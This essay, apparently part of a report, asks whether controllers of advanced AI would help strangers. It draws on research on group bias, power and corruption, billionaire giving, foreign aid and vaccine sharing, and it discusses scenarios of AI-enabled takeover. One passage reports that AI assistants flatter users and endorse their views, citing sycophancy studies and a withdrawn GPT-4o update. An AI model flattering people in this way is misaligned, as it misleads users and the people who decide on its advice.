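In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), the psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted teenage boys in Bristol into groups by trivial criteria, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and had them divide money between other boys. In one payment table, the options ranged from 7 points for a member of their own group and 1 for an outsider to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. The last option was best for both recipients and cost the chooser nothing. The boys tended to choose options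 well short of it, giving up some of their own group's money to keep the outsider from getting more than the insider.

### Whether the biases survive when help is free

Jones and Rachlin's formula implies that social distance should stop mattering when help is free. The value *v* that a person places on someone else's gain stays above zero however large the distance *N* is, so a person who loses nothing by helping should help even the most distant stranger. Group loyalty should also stop mattering if people give outsiders a smaller but still positive weight.

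Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which the same people can help close and distant recipients, or insiders and outsiders, as the cost of helping falls step by step to nothing. In Lu and Löckenhoff's *Age Differences in Social Discounting and Charitable Giving in a U.S. Sample* (2025), 432 American adults chose between $100 for a person at each of five social distances and various sums for themselves, including $0, which made helping free. The reported results combine all the sums, so they do not show whether anyone refused to help a distant person when helping cost nothing.

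In Tajfel's experiment, the closest evidence on groups, boys withheld gains from outsiders even though giving them would have cost the boys nothing. Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, also sorted people by their taste in paintings and gave them games like those of Charness and Rabin, some of which let them help another person at no cost to themselves. Participants chose the option with the largest total payoff more often when the other person was in their own group, though this result combines free and costly choices. Together these experiments suggest that group bias persists even when helping costs nothing. But Tajfel's boys seem to have cared about which group came out ahead, and a controller's group would already be far ahead, so this motive may be weaker for a controller.

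In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, the choosers also lost nothing, but they had to divide a fixed sum, so giving a dollar to the stranger meant giving a dollar less to the friend. A controller with enough for everyone would face this trade-off less often. He would still face it whenever he had to decide whose needs came first, or who got something scarce such as land.

### A nation first, or a company

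The people controllers felt loyal to would depend on whether the controllers came from a national AI project or a company. The leaders of a national project might think first of their fellow citizens, while the heads of a company whose staff had worked together for years might think first of colleagues, shareholders and friends. Most of humanity would be outside either group. In a world of 10 billion people, concern limited to a country of 300 million would cover 3% of the population, and concern limited to a company's 5,000 staff would cover one person in two million.

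People usually reply that favouritism hardly matters when there is enough for everyone. If a controller gives his compatriots mansions and everyone else a comfortable flat, nobody is homeless. Ordinary people's bias is modest enough to support this reply. Cappelen and colleagues show that, if the value of money to a recipient rises with its logarithm, the shares people choose are proportional to the weights they give insiders and strangers. A split of 63 to 37 therefore means that an insider counts about 1.7 times as much as a stranger.

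Suppose a controller spends $100 trillion on 10 billion people, of whom 300 million are his compatriots, and uses the same logarithmic rule.

| How much more a compatriot counts | Each compatriot gets | Each foreigner gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1.7 times | $16,700 | $9,800 |
| 100 times | $252,000 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 times | $332,000 | $33 |

With an ordinary amount of bias, foreigners lose only 2% of an equal share. Even if each compatriot counted 10,000 times as much as a foreigner, each foreigner would get $33,000 from a fortune a thousand times larger. Favouring a small circle takes even less from everyone else. If 5,000 colleagues each counted 10,000 times as much as anyone else, each colleague would get nearly $100 million and every other person about $9,950.

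All of this assumes that the controller cares less about giving insiders another dollar as they grow richer. If each extra dollar for a compatriot were worth as much to him as the last, he would give foreigners nothing, however slight his bias. In about one in seven of the survey's decisions, the respondent gave everything to the insider. Some of these respondents might have shared a sum large enough to make their friend rich, but the survey didn't include that question.

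Governments also tend to set rules about who qualifies for help, and these rules can turn a slight preference into total exclusion. Someone who thinks a compatriot matters 1.7 times as much as a foreigner may still support a programme that pays only citizens, as some states do with their oil revenue. Foreigners then get nothing, even though almost everyone thinks they matter to some degree. A payment to every living person would avoid this problem, but the controller would have to choose it, and an official who answers to one nation is unlikely to be the first to propose it.

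The order in which people get help also matters. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Western countries secured a large share of the world's vaccines for their own people before sending doses to poorer countries. The surplus did eventually reach others, which supports the hopeful argument, but it came too late for people who died waiting. If AI took away wages around the world within a few years, a national project might spend those years supporting its own unemployed while people elsewhere went hungry.

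Favouritism would be most dangerous if controllers came to power during a conflict. In most of the experiments, people gave extra help to insiders rather than showing hostility to outsiders, but they were harsher towards groups they thought they were in conflict with. If states race for advanced AI, the winner's leaders might see the losing country as an enemy. They would then be deciding whether to help people who were both strangers and enemies, and they might see any help as a risk to themselves.

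## Would the people in control be like other people?

Most people in the experiments described so far were students, shoppers or members of survey panels. Premise 6 is that the controllers of advanced AI will treat strangers about as well as these people do. It could be false because people with unusual characters are more likely to get control, or because having control changes people, even ordinary ones.

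When a minister takes bribes, outsiders can rarely tell whether politics attracts dishonest people or office made him dishonest. To separate these effects, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave power to people at random and watched how they used it, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Choosing AI's controllers carefully could reduce the harm from the kinds of people power attracts, but it would do much less about how power changes them.

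### People who would seize control

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that someone who seized control would probably be less moral than average. He mainly asks whether a takeover by a person would be worse than one by AI systems, and he leans towards thinking it would, though he calls his note rough. People differ enormously in how kind they are, and whoever takes over the world will not be a random person. Davidson expects him to be self-obsessed, with traits from the dark triad: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse).

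The strength of this argument depends on how much more likely such people are to seize control. Suppose one person in ten has these traits. If they are twice as likely as anyone else to seize control, 18% of those who seize control will have the traits. If they are 20 times as likely, 69% will.

Davidson also argues that we should infer less from a takeover, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-term goals. A person without that respect might take over to end poverty. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in support of the view that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely. If so, an easy and safe takeover would be much weaker evidence of bad character than one that required years of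 lies and violence.

One forum commenter suggests that an AI-enabled takeover could require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate than past takeovers did, and more technical foresight. The commenter is therefore unsure whether the resulting dictator would have worse values than the average person, but does not find this very comforting because they have a low opinion of the average person's values.

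This reply fits a company founder who saw early what AI could do. It is less convincing for the other likely controllers. A head of state has already fought his way up through politics, and an insider who plants hidden instructions in an automated army has to deceive his colleagues. Seeing early what AI could do also doesn't make someone kind. At best, the reply shows that a controller might be no worse than the people in the experiments, some of whom refused to help even when helping cost them nothing.

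Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power. They add that if several people have access to an AI system able to dominate humanity, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate everyone else. Suppose 20 people have access and each independently has a 5% chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is 64%, and that person is likely to be among the least scrupulous of the 20.

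### Whether a secure ruler would behave better

Davidson's main counterpoint is that people with dark triad traits often mistreat others because they gain something by it. A dictator today may jail journalists because they could help bring him down. A ruler who leads the world and has abundant wealth would gain much less from hurting anyone, so he might behave more morally once his power is secure.

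But security would also remove practical reasons to be kind. A forum commenter who disputes that human control would go well argues that conquerors were sometimes nice because most of them needed other people's cooperation. Hitler protected his inner circle while he pursued genocide, and the commenter thinks this was because he depended on them. A ruler with machines to do everything would not depend on anyone.

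Another commenter replied that most human desires, beyond physical ones, are about other people. Rulers want love, admiration or respect, so a controller would want people around him and care how they felt. The first commenter was not reassured, because a ruler can also enjoy making people cower. AI companions might also be funnier, more attractive and friendlier than any human, and then even a sociable controller would have little need for other people.

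Davidson's counterpoint is most persuasive when applied to cruelty used as a means to an end. A controller who no longer gains from cruelty still needs a reason to help others. Wealth also does not remove sadism or a desire for revenge, which Davidson thinks are more likely in a human ruler than in an AI system.

### How many people could be trusted

One forum writer argued that few people are more sadistic than empathetic, that a controller could help humanity just by telling his AI systems to do it, and that many people would enjoy being hailed as a benevolent hero. A critic took this to mean that about 99% of people have more empathy than sadism and that 90% to 99% of those could be trusted to control the world, which would make 89% to 98% of humanity safe controllers.

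The critic guesses that more than half of people would become corrupt with that much power or already have traits such as sadism or narcissism. He thinks more than half of the rest would do enormous harm despite meaning well, which leaves less than a quarter of people in neither group. For example, a well-meaning controller might permanently impose a religion or an ideology and discover too late that it had terrible consequences.

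To support the first step, the critic cites rough prevalences of 6% for narcissism, 4% for sadism and 1% to 10% for psychopathy, depending on the definition. Allowing for overlap, he estimates that 8% to 10% of people have at least one of these traits. He also guesses that the odds of psychopathy or narcissism are about five times as high among people who will run advanced AI projects. If that applied to all three traits, a prevalence of 10% in the population would become about 36% among project heads.

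That figure is frightening for a job that one person might hold for life, but it leaves nearly two-thirds of project heads with none of the traits. How common the traits are therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it is about whether power corrupts ordinary people and whether good intentions are enough, and the forum writers had only intuitions about both questions. The traits also vary by degree, so any percentage depends on where researchers draw the line.

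### Controllers who rise lawfully

Someone could gain control of advanced AI without seizing power. A company could outcompete its rivals until its head controlled most of the world's capable AI, or voters could elect a president whose government then built the strongest systems. Davidson's argument about selection applies less to these people, because investors, customers and voters can reject someone who is obviously malicious. But they still have to be unusually ambitious, and the winners of a long contest may be those who cared least about the losers.

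A controller who gained power lawfully will not necessarily behave well afterwards. Once nobody can overrule him, he has to choose between giving control back and keeping it. Keeping it takes much less ruthlessness than a coup, since he only has to carry on as before, and he can tell himself that anyone else would do worse. So people who would never seize power might still refuse to give it up.

Lawful controllers will probably come from rich and highly educated groups, and experiments have tested how members of these groups divide money. Raymond Fisman and three colleagues gave 208 students at Yale Law School, which has produced many judges and politicians, money to divide with an anonymous partner. They compared these students with 309 Americans aged 40 or under who broadly represented the population (The Practice, *Economic Inequality*, 2015). They varied the price of giving, so that in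 some rounds a dollar given away became $10 for the partner (ABA Journal, *Study of Yale law students helps explain economic inequality, authors say*).

The researchers called people efficiency-focused if they gave a larger share when giving was cheaper, and equality-focused if they gave a smaller share. By this definition, the students in Andreoni and Miller's study who always made the two payments equal were equality-focused. Almost 80% of the law students were efficiency-focused, compared with just under 50% of the public.

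These future elites responded most to cheap opportunities to help, which seems to support the hopeful argument. But they were also more likely than the public to be selfish, meaning that they put no weight on the other person's payment, and a low price doesn't make selfish people give. Efficiency-focused people give less when helping is expensive, so a controller like them would become more generous if AI made the things strangers need cheaper, but not if it only made him richer.

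Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the law students by more than ten to one, so a controller's politics may be a poor guide to how he shares. Students who favored efficiency in the experiment were more likely to go into the private sector later, while those who favored equality were more likely to go into non-profit work. In a separate experiment, Ivy League business students divided other people's earnings much more unequally than the average American did. Many tolerated inequality even when it came from luck, a view that would favor a controller who owed his position to being first.

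### Whether the rich are less generous

The psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues made the best-known case that high status makes people less kind. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) describes four of their experiments. Lower-class people gave more to a stranger in a dictator game, thought people should donate a larger share of their salary, sent more in a trust game and were more willing to help a lab partner who had arrived late. In seven other experiments, upper-class people were more likely to take goods from others, lie in negotiations and approve of unethical behaviour at work. Piff's explanation is that poorer people depend on others, so they pay more attention to them and feel more compassion.

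These experiments were small, with 81 to 155 people in each of the first four. The psychologist Gregory Francis calculated that, even if the effects in the other seven were real, samples of that size would give significant results in all seven only about 2% of the time. He suspected that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished. Two later attempts to replicate findings by Piff's group failed.

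Korndörfer and colleagues then looked for the effect in eight analyses of large, mostly representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. They mostly found the opposite, and none of the analyses showed the negative effect Piff had reported. Higher-class people were more likely to donate and volunteer, gave a larger percentage of their income, and were more trusting and trustworthy towards a stranger in a game played by 1,421 people.

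A statistic on charitable giving that people often quote against the rich leaves out households that gave nothing, which are more common among the poor. In American data from 2007, the poorest households that donated gave 4.3% of their income to charity, and the richest donors gave 2.1%. If half of the poorest households gave nothing, the average for that whole group would be about 2.2%, almost the same as for the rich donors.

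People may exaggerate their kindness in surveys. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. They put envelopes addressed to somebody else through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Each envelope was partly transparent and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could use. Reposting the envelope would take about three minutes.

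| What the envelope held | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer card, useless to anyone else | 86% | 48% |
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |

The transfer cards, which were worthless to the households that received them, give the fairer comparison of rich and poor, because a poor family has more use for a stranger's cash. Poor households also returned fewer envelopes as the weeks passed after payday, and rich households showed no such trend, which suggests that people do fewer small kindnesses when they are worried about money. A controller would have no such worries. However, about one rich household in seven did not return its card. The envelopes also belonged to someone else, so the test is better evidence that a rich controller would leave people's property alone than that he would pay them an income.

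For *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy ran dictator games with Dutch people who had at least €1 million in the bank. The millionaires gave more than participants in any earlier study. They gave more to poor recipients who had to accept any offer than to those who could reject an unfair one, whereas Güth's students gave more to strangers who could reject an offer. This is some of the best evidence for premise 6, since the millionaires were rich, the recipients were powerless and the sums were trivial to the giver. But the millionaires had volunteered, and people who volunteer for experiments may be kinder than those who refuse.

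Some evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the Dutch studies. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports that people in higher-status suburbs returned more lost letters. *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?* describes studies in which German pupils at better schools gave more in the dictator game than those at worse schools, and doctors gave more than nurses.

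Stéphane Côté and colleagues suggested that the rich are less generous where inequality is high, which could explain why Piff's American results differ from European ones. If they are right, concentrated control of AI would be the worst case, because it would create more inequality than any society has had. Andreoni and colleagues' result hardly changed when they adjusted for inequality within neighbourhoods, but they studied the Netherlands, which is fairly equal. Household surveys seldom reach billionaires, whose recorded donations are more direct evidence of their behaviour.

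### What power over others does to people

Being rich is different from having power over particular people. Bendahan and colleagues randomly made 162 Swiss business students leaders and gave them other students in the room as followers. By default, a leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 and make his followers lose 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, to take 150 and make their followers lose 180 in total. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) repeated the design with business students at another European university and analysed 149 leaders.

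| Leader's position | Took extra points, Bendahan and colleagues | Took extra points, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The first column of percentages comes from a statistical model and the second from simple counts. Leaders with the fourth option were more selfish in both experiments, but extra followers made leaders more selfish only in the first experiment. Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with three followers scored lower on a test of principled moral reasoning, although they took no more money.

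Neither experiment shows clearly that power changes people's character. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, so he may simply have been more tempted. With three followers, each lost only 20 of the 60 points, so taking the money may have seemed less harmful. Both would also be true of a controller, who could gain a great deal by taking a little from each of billions of people. The experiments are less like cases where helping costs almost nothing, because a leader who left the 50 points alone gave up 5 points for every 6 he saved his followers.

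Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before assigning roles, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. All the leaders began with one follower. Some later got two more followers, and then the fourth option as well. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not take the extra points, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took them in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew.

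Most of the change came when the more lucrative option appeared, which again suggests that temptation was the cause. Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at first, but their honesty did not stop them from taking more as their power grew. If this holds for controllers, choosing an honest person would lead to better behavior at first but would not guarantee it ten years later.

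Much of the older research on power is less reliable. Experimenters usually asked people to remember a time when they had power over someone, or told them to play a manager. Giurge and colleagues warn that participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* found that the effects of recalling such a time shrink or even reverse when people struggle to remember one. These studies are a form of social priming, in which a small cue is supposed to change behaviour. In Times Higher Education's *Reproducibility in psychology ‘hinges on author role in replication’*, the psychologist Erik Mac Giolla says his team could not find one convincing independent replication in that field.

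Giurge and colleagues' result is also fragile. They left out 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When they included these leaders, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may be less selfish when they can work out who their followers are, but a controller would know almost none of his dependants.

Some findings suggest that power frees people to do what they already wanted. Giurge and colleagues describe work by David Dubois and others in which power made people more likely to lie for their own benefit and less likely to lie for someone else's. They also describe an experiment by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues in which power made people more self-interested, but less so when the other person was completely powerless. This fits the Dutch millionaires' kindness to recipients who had no say. Perhaps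 some people feel responsible for those who depend on them completely. If so, everyone else's helplessness under concentrated control would slightly favour the hopeful argument.

### Flattery from people and machines

Even if a controller's character stayed the same, what people told him would change. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast shows how this can happen when subordinates depend on a superior's opinion of their work. The superior cannot check everything, so he judges a report partly by whether it fits what he already believes. Subordinates realise this and shift their reports towards his view.

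Suppose a controller believes that his aid reaches 95% of the people who need it, and five advisers each know that the true figure is 80%. If each reported 92%, he would conclude that five people had independently confirmed that he was nearly right, when he had mostly heard his own guess repeated. He would be more confident but no better informed, and would see no reason to spend more. If the advisers also told him how grateful everyone was, he might come to think that he deserved his position.

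He may also listen less. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which people with power ignored advice, became overconfident and were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Some of that evidence comes from the methods that other psychologists now doubt, but people have an incentive to flatter a ruler whether or not power changes him.

AI assistants can flatter too, for a similar reason. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading assistants consistently told users what they seemed to want to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their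 experiments, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering assistant became surer they were right and less willing to make up, yet they rated the flattering assistant more highly.

Companies have a reason to correct flattery in their AI models while they have many users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. Under concentrated control, the user whose opinion counted most would be the one being praised. Human courtiers sometimes contradict each other out of rivalry, and rival controllers might also contradict one another, but a thousand copies of one assistant would tend to make the same mistake.

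A controller who wanted the truth could learn it more easily than kings could. His AI assistants need not fear punishment, and he could order them to argue against him, check his advisers' figures and report what people said about him when they felt free to speak. But, as with his briefings, nobody could stop him from telling the assistants to stop criticizing him.

Flattery also weakens the forum writer's hope that people would use such power well because they enjoy being hailed as heroes. That motive works only if a controller has to help people to win their praise. People who depended on him for food would praise him whatever he did, and his assistants could assure him that the praise was sincere.

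## What rich individuals and governments have done when help was cheap

Experimenters cannot put anyone in charge of a great fortune or a country, so the evidence here comes from real cases. Billionaires, rich states and oil-rich rulers have all had chances to save or improve many lives for a small share of what they had. Most of them faced taxes, voters or rebels that a controller of advanced AI might not, so the comparison is only partial.

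### How much billionaires give away

By 2023, the 400 richest Americans had given more than $250 billion to charity over their lifetimes, less than 6% of their combined wealth, according to Forbes estimates reported in ThinkAdvisor's *11 Most Generous Billionaires* (2023). Forbes's 2025 count, which Graphic Online republished, put the total at $319 billion, or 4.6%. About three-quarters of the 400 had given away less than 5%. Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, so it leaves out money still in a donor's own foundation.

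Billionaires' total giving rose by about $69 billion between the two counts, but the percentage fell because their fortunes grew by about $2 trillion. They gave away roughly 3% of what they gained, though this estimate is crude because the list's membership changed. Americans as a whole give about 2% of their income to charity. On these figures the very rich look much like everyone else, which fits fixed-share giving.

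The share that rich people give varies widely around the average. Elon Musk had given 0.06% of his fortune (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*). The 25 biggest American givers had together given 14% of theirs by the end of 2025 (The Business Standard, *America's most generous givers*). The investor George Soros has given about 76% (Lake (2026), *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*), and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie gave about 90% before he died in 1919 (Lichtenberg (2026), *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'*). The table applies these shares to the earlier example of a controller with $100 trillion in a world of 10 billion other people.

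| If the controller gave the same share as | Share given | Each other person would get |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 0.06% | $6 |
| The 400 richest Americans | 4.6% | $460 |
| The 25 biggest American givers | 14% | $1,400 |
| George Soros | 76% | $7,600 |
| Andrew Carnegie | 90% | $9,000 |

Everyone else's welfare would therefore depend heavily on which rich person was in control. The richest are also not the most generous. IBTimes UK notes that 17 of the top 25 donors had given away more than 10% of their wealth, but only one of the 12 richest Americans had. One reason is that anyone who gives away most of a fortune drops down the list of the richest.

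### The Giving Pledge after fifteen years

In 2010 Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates launched the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or at death. The promise has no legal force, and the organisation does not check whether signers keep it.

The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* followed the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in its first year. Thirty-two are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has grown by 166% since 2010 after inflation. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, has met the pledge's target of giving away half, counting gifts as a share of gifts plus remaining wealth. Of the 22 American signers from any year who have died, eight met the target, and only the duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney gave away his entire fortune, $8 billion,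 before he died.

The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. The Pledge's organisers replied that the institute's report was misleading and relied on incomplete data, according to Lutz (2025). Living signers also have until death to keep their promise, and lawyers are still settling some dead signers' estates. But the original signers volunteered, so they were probably more generous than other billionaires, and most still gained wealth faster than they gave it away.

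About 80% of the $206 billion that the original signers have given went to private foundations. This money has left their personal fortunes, but the donors or their families often still control it. The living signers' foundations held $120 billion in 2023, and the median one paid out 9.2% that year.

American tax law also makes these gifts cheaper. The institute estimates that deductions can cover up to 74 cents of each dollar that the richest households donate. A controller of advanced AI who paid no tax would not get this discount.

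Support for the Pledge has weakened. Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* reports that a few dozen billionaires joined in the past five years, compared with more than a hundred in the first five. Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 that he was "amending" his promise so he could fund his own research institute. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signers to leave (Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Thiel has said he warned Musk that Musk's money would otherwise go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates. Some rich people evidently hold back because they dislike what the money would do, so a lower cost would not change their minds.

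Buffett is the best example of satiable preferences. The journalist Lars Hanson recounts in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (2026) that Buffett promised in 2010 to give more than 99% of his wealth to philanthropy, because he thought spending more than a small fraction of it on his family would not make them happier. When he died on 1 December 2026, he had given away at least $66 billion but still had about $160 billion, because his shares had gained value faster than he gave them away. The remaining shares must go to four family foundations by the end of 2034.

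Buffett kept his word but changed his mind about who would benefit. Most of his early gifts went to the Gates Foundation, which works largely on global health. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice*, his children's foundations support causes such as early education in the United States, reproductive health care, and food security. These may be excellent causes, but for a poor family abroad, the change could matter as much as whether Buffett gave at all.

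### Whether giving 5% is selfish

Matthew Barnett, who expects aligned AI to serve mainly its users' own consumption, cited the 2023 Forbes figure in an online debate. He argued that billionaires, like most people, are mostly selfish, and that becoming thousands of times richer does not change them much. One critic objected that quite a few extremely rich people had promised to give away large fractions of their fortunes, and that even if they did so to look good, a controller of advanced AI might want to look good too. Barnett replied that promises to give after death are weak evidence of kindness, because a dead person has no selfish use for money.

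Another critic accepted the figure but drew the opposite lesson from it. The debate had begun with the claim that the typical American gives nothing to relieve poverty abroad, but this critic thought billionaires' behaviour suggested a share closer to 10% than 0.1%. Ten percent of a large enough fortune would be an enormous amount of help.

They also disagreed about whether being able to live longer would make people give less. Many billionaires expect to die within a few decades and cannot buy much extra life, yet they keep most of their money. A controller with better medicine might have more to spend it on. The second critic doubted that this would matter unless people wanted to live for more than 10³⁰ years, because an advanced civilisation could reach such vast resources.

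Barnett is right about the share, though his critics are right about the amount. A controller who gave 4.6% of his income every year could pay 10 billion people $40,000 each once that income reached about $8,700 trillion, roughly one and a half times the output that Bostrom and colleagues imagine. But this assumes that he divides the money equally among everyone, and billionaires don't come close to doing that. *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in their Altruism?* argues that too much of their giving goes to elite universities, private galleries and vanity projects. The philosopher Peter Singer once asked why the Giving Pledge did not focus on the global poor, and was told that such a condition might put people off signing.

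Commenters on that essay replied that ordinary donors are no better, since most American giving goes to churches and local causes. One believed billionaires give a larger share of their income to global problems than other Americans do, though he admitted data were hard to find.

The largest gifts to global health support the critics. Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates have given more than $52 billion, largely to improve health and reduce poverty, according to ProPakistani (2026). One of their first big gifts was $750 million to start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. This was less than 1% of Gates's fortune at the time. Gavi has since helped vaccinate more than a billion children and estimates that this has prevented more than 17 million deaths, although governments have paid most of the cost. In 2025 Gates said his foundation would spend about $200 billion more and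 close by the end of 2045.

A controller of advanced AI as generous as Bill Gates would do the world enormous good. Billionaires as a group are less generous, partly because they can tell themselves that governments will look after the poor, an excuse that a lone controller would not have.

### Foreign aid

Rich governments have also had plenty of chances to help strangers cheaply. Official development assistance is government money, given as grants or loans on easy terms, for the welfare and economic development of poorer countries. It excludes nearly all military aid (Our World in Data's *Foreign aid given as a share of national income*). In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income (OECD 2026), down from 0.34% in 2024. Aid fell 23.1% after inflation, the largest fall on record, and *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia 2026) cites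 a projection of a further 6.9% fall in 2026.

Foreign aid since 1960 offers a rough test of whether wealth makes governments more generous. In 1960, donor countries gave about 0.5% of their national income, when their average person was perhaps a third as rich as today. Total aid has since grown several times over, but its share of national income has roughly halved. The United Nations set a target of 0.7% in 1970, and only four countries met it in 2024. The donors of 1960 had motives besides kindness, such as winning allies in the Cold War, so the decline may reflect politics more than a loss of sympathy.

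Even a tiny share of a rich country's income can help many people. In 2003, President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, an American programme against AIDS in poor countries. It has cost more than $100 billion in total, or about 0.03% of American national income a year, and the US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Both American parties supported it for two decades. Most of the people it saved were Africans who could not vote in the United States and had little to offer in return.

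### The end of USAID

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) delivered most American aid on a budget of less than 1% of federal spending. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Musk, who was leading the administration's spending cuts, wrote that his team had spent a weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". By March the government had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes, and in July it closed the agency and moved what was left to the State Department.

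In his order, Trump called the aid bureaucracy out of line with American interests and often hostile to American values. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that USAID had achieved little since the Cold War and had enriched a network of non-governmental organisations at taxpayers' expense, and that countries receiving American money often voted against the United States at the UN. He promised to keep programmes that save lives. Others thought poor countries should pay for their own clinics. UZA's *Rivojlanayotgan mamlakatlarga xalqaro yordam rekord darajada kamaydi* (2026) includes an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, which thinks that cuts could make spending more efficient and push governments to reform, but that they also risk humanitarian crises and worse debt.

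American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, UZA reports. This drop accounted for three-quarters of the worldwide decline in aid (Malay Mail, 2026). The $29 billion that the United States still gave was about 0.1% of its national income.

*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti et al., 2025) compared death rates in 133 countries and territories that received different amounts of USAID money. It estimated that the agency had prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, and that the cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. Brooke Nichols of Boston University keeps a running estimate of deaths from the cuts, which had reached about 600,000 by November 2025, two-thirds of them children. Rubio told Congress in May 2025 that nobody had died because of the cuts.

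These numbers come from models, because nobody has counted the deaths. The 92 million is 4.4 million a year, but Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development estimate that all American aid saves about 3.3 million lives a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.6 million. Countries that got more money may also have improved for other reasons, and other donors or local governments may fill part of the gap. Even the lower estimates imply a huge loss of life for a very small saving. Better numbers will be hard to get, because the government also stopped paying for the household surveys that many poor countries use to measure child deaths.

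Early in 2025 KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that Americans on average thought foreign aid took up 26% of the federal budget. The real figure is about 1%. After respondents were told this, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34%. That supports premise 3 for many voters, but a third still thought 1% was too much. The officials who closed the agency already knew the budget.

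The closure also counts against premise 7, that the help will last. Programmes that had run for decades under presidents of both parties lost their funding within weeks, although Congress had approved the money and aid groups went to court. If control were concentrated, there would be no Congress to restore the funding and no other country able to step in.

Donors also had more pressing uses for their money. World military spending reached a record $2.9 trillion in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026), about 17 times what the donors gave in aid. Governments that feel threatened by each other can spend almost any amount of wealth on their militaries, and rival controllers of AI might do the same.

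### Sharing vaccines in 2021

The COVID-19 vaccines gave rich countries a chance to help others and benefit themselves. In May 2021 Ruchir Agarwal and Gita Gopinath of the International Monetary Fund published *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They estimated that vaccinating most of the world, along with better testing and treatment, would cost $50 billion, less than 0.1% of what rich countries produced that year. They also estimated that it would add about $9 trillion to world output by 2025. Rich countries would get about 40% of that gain, roughly 70 times the cost of the whole plan.

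Rich countries shared much less than that. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. That November, the World Health Organization (WHO) complained that six times as many people were getting boosters worldwide each day as were getting first doses in low-income countries.

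Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population against COVID-19 by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues (2022) estimated that unequal sharing of vaccines caused about 1.3 million deaths. Both figures depend on guesses about how the virus would have spread, and Watson's also depends on the assumption that countries with weak health systems could have given the injections in time.

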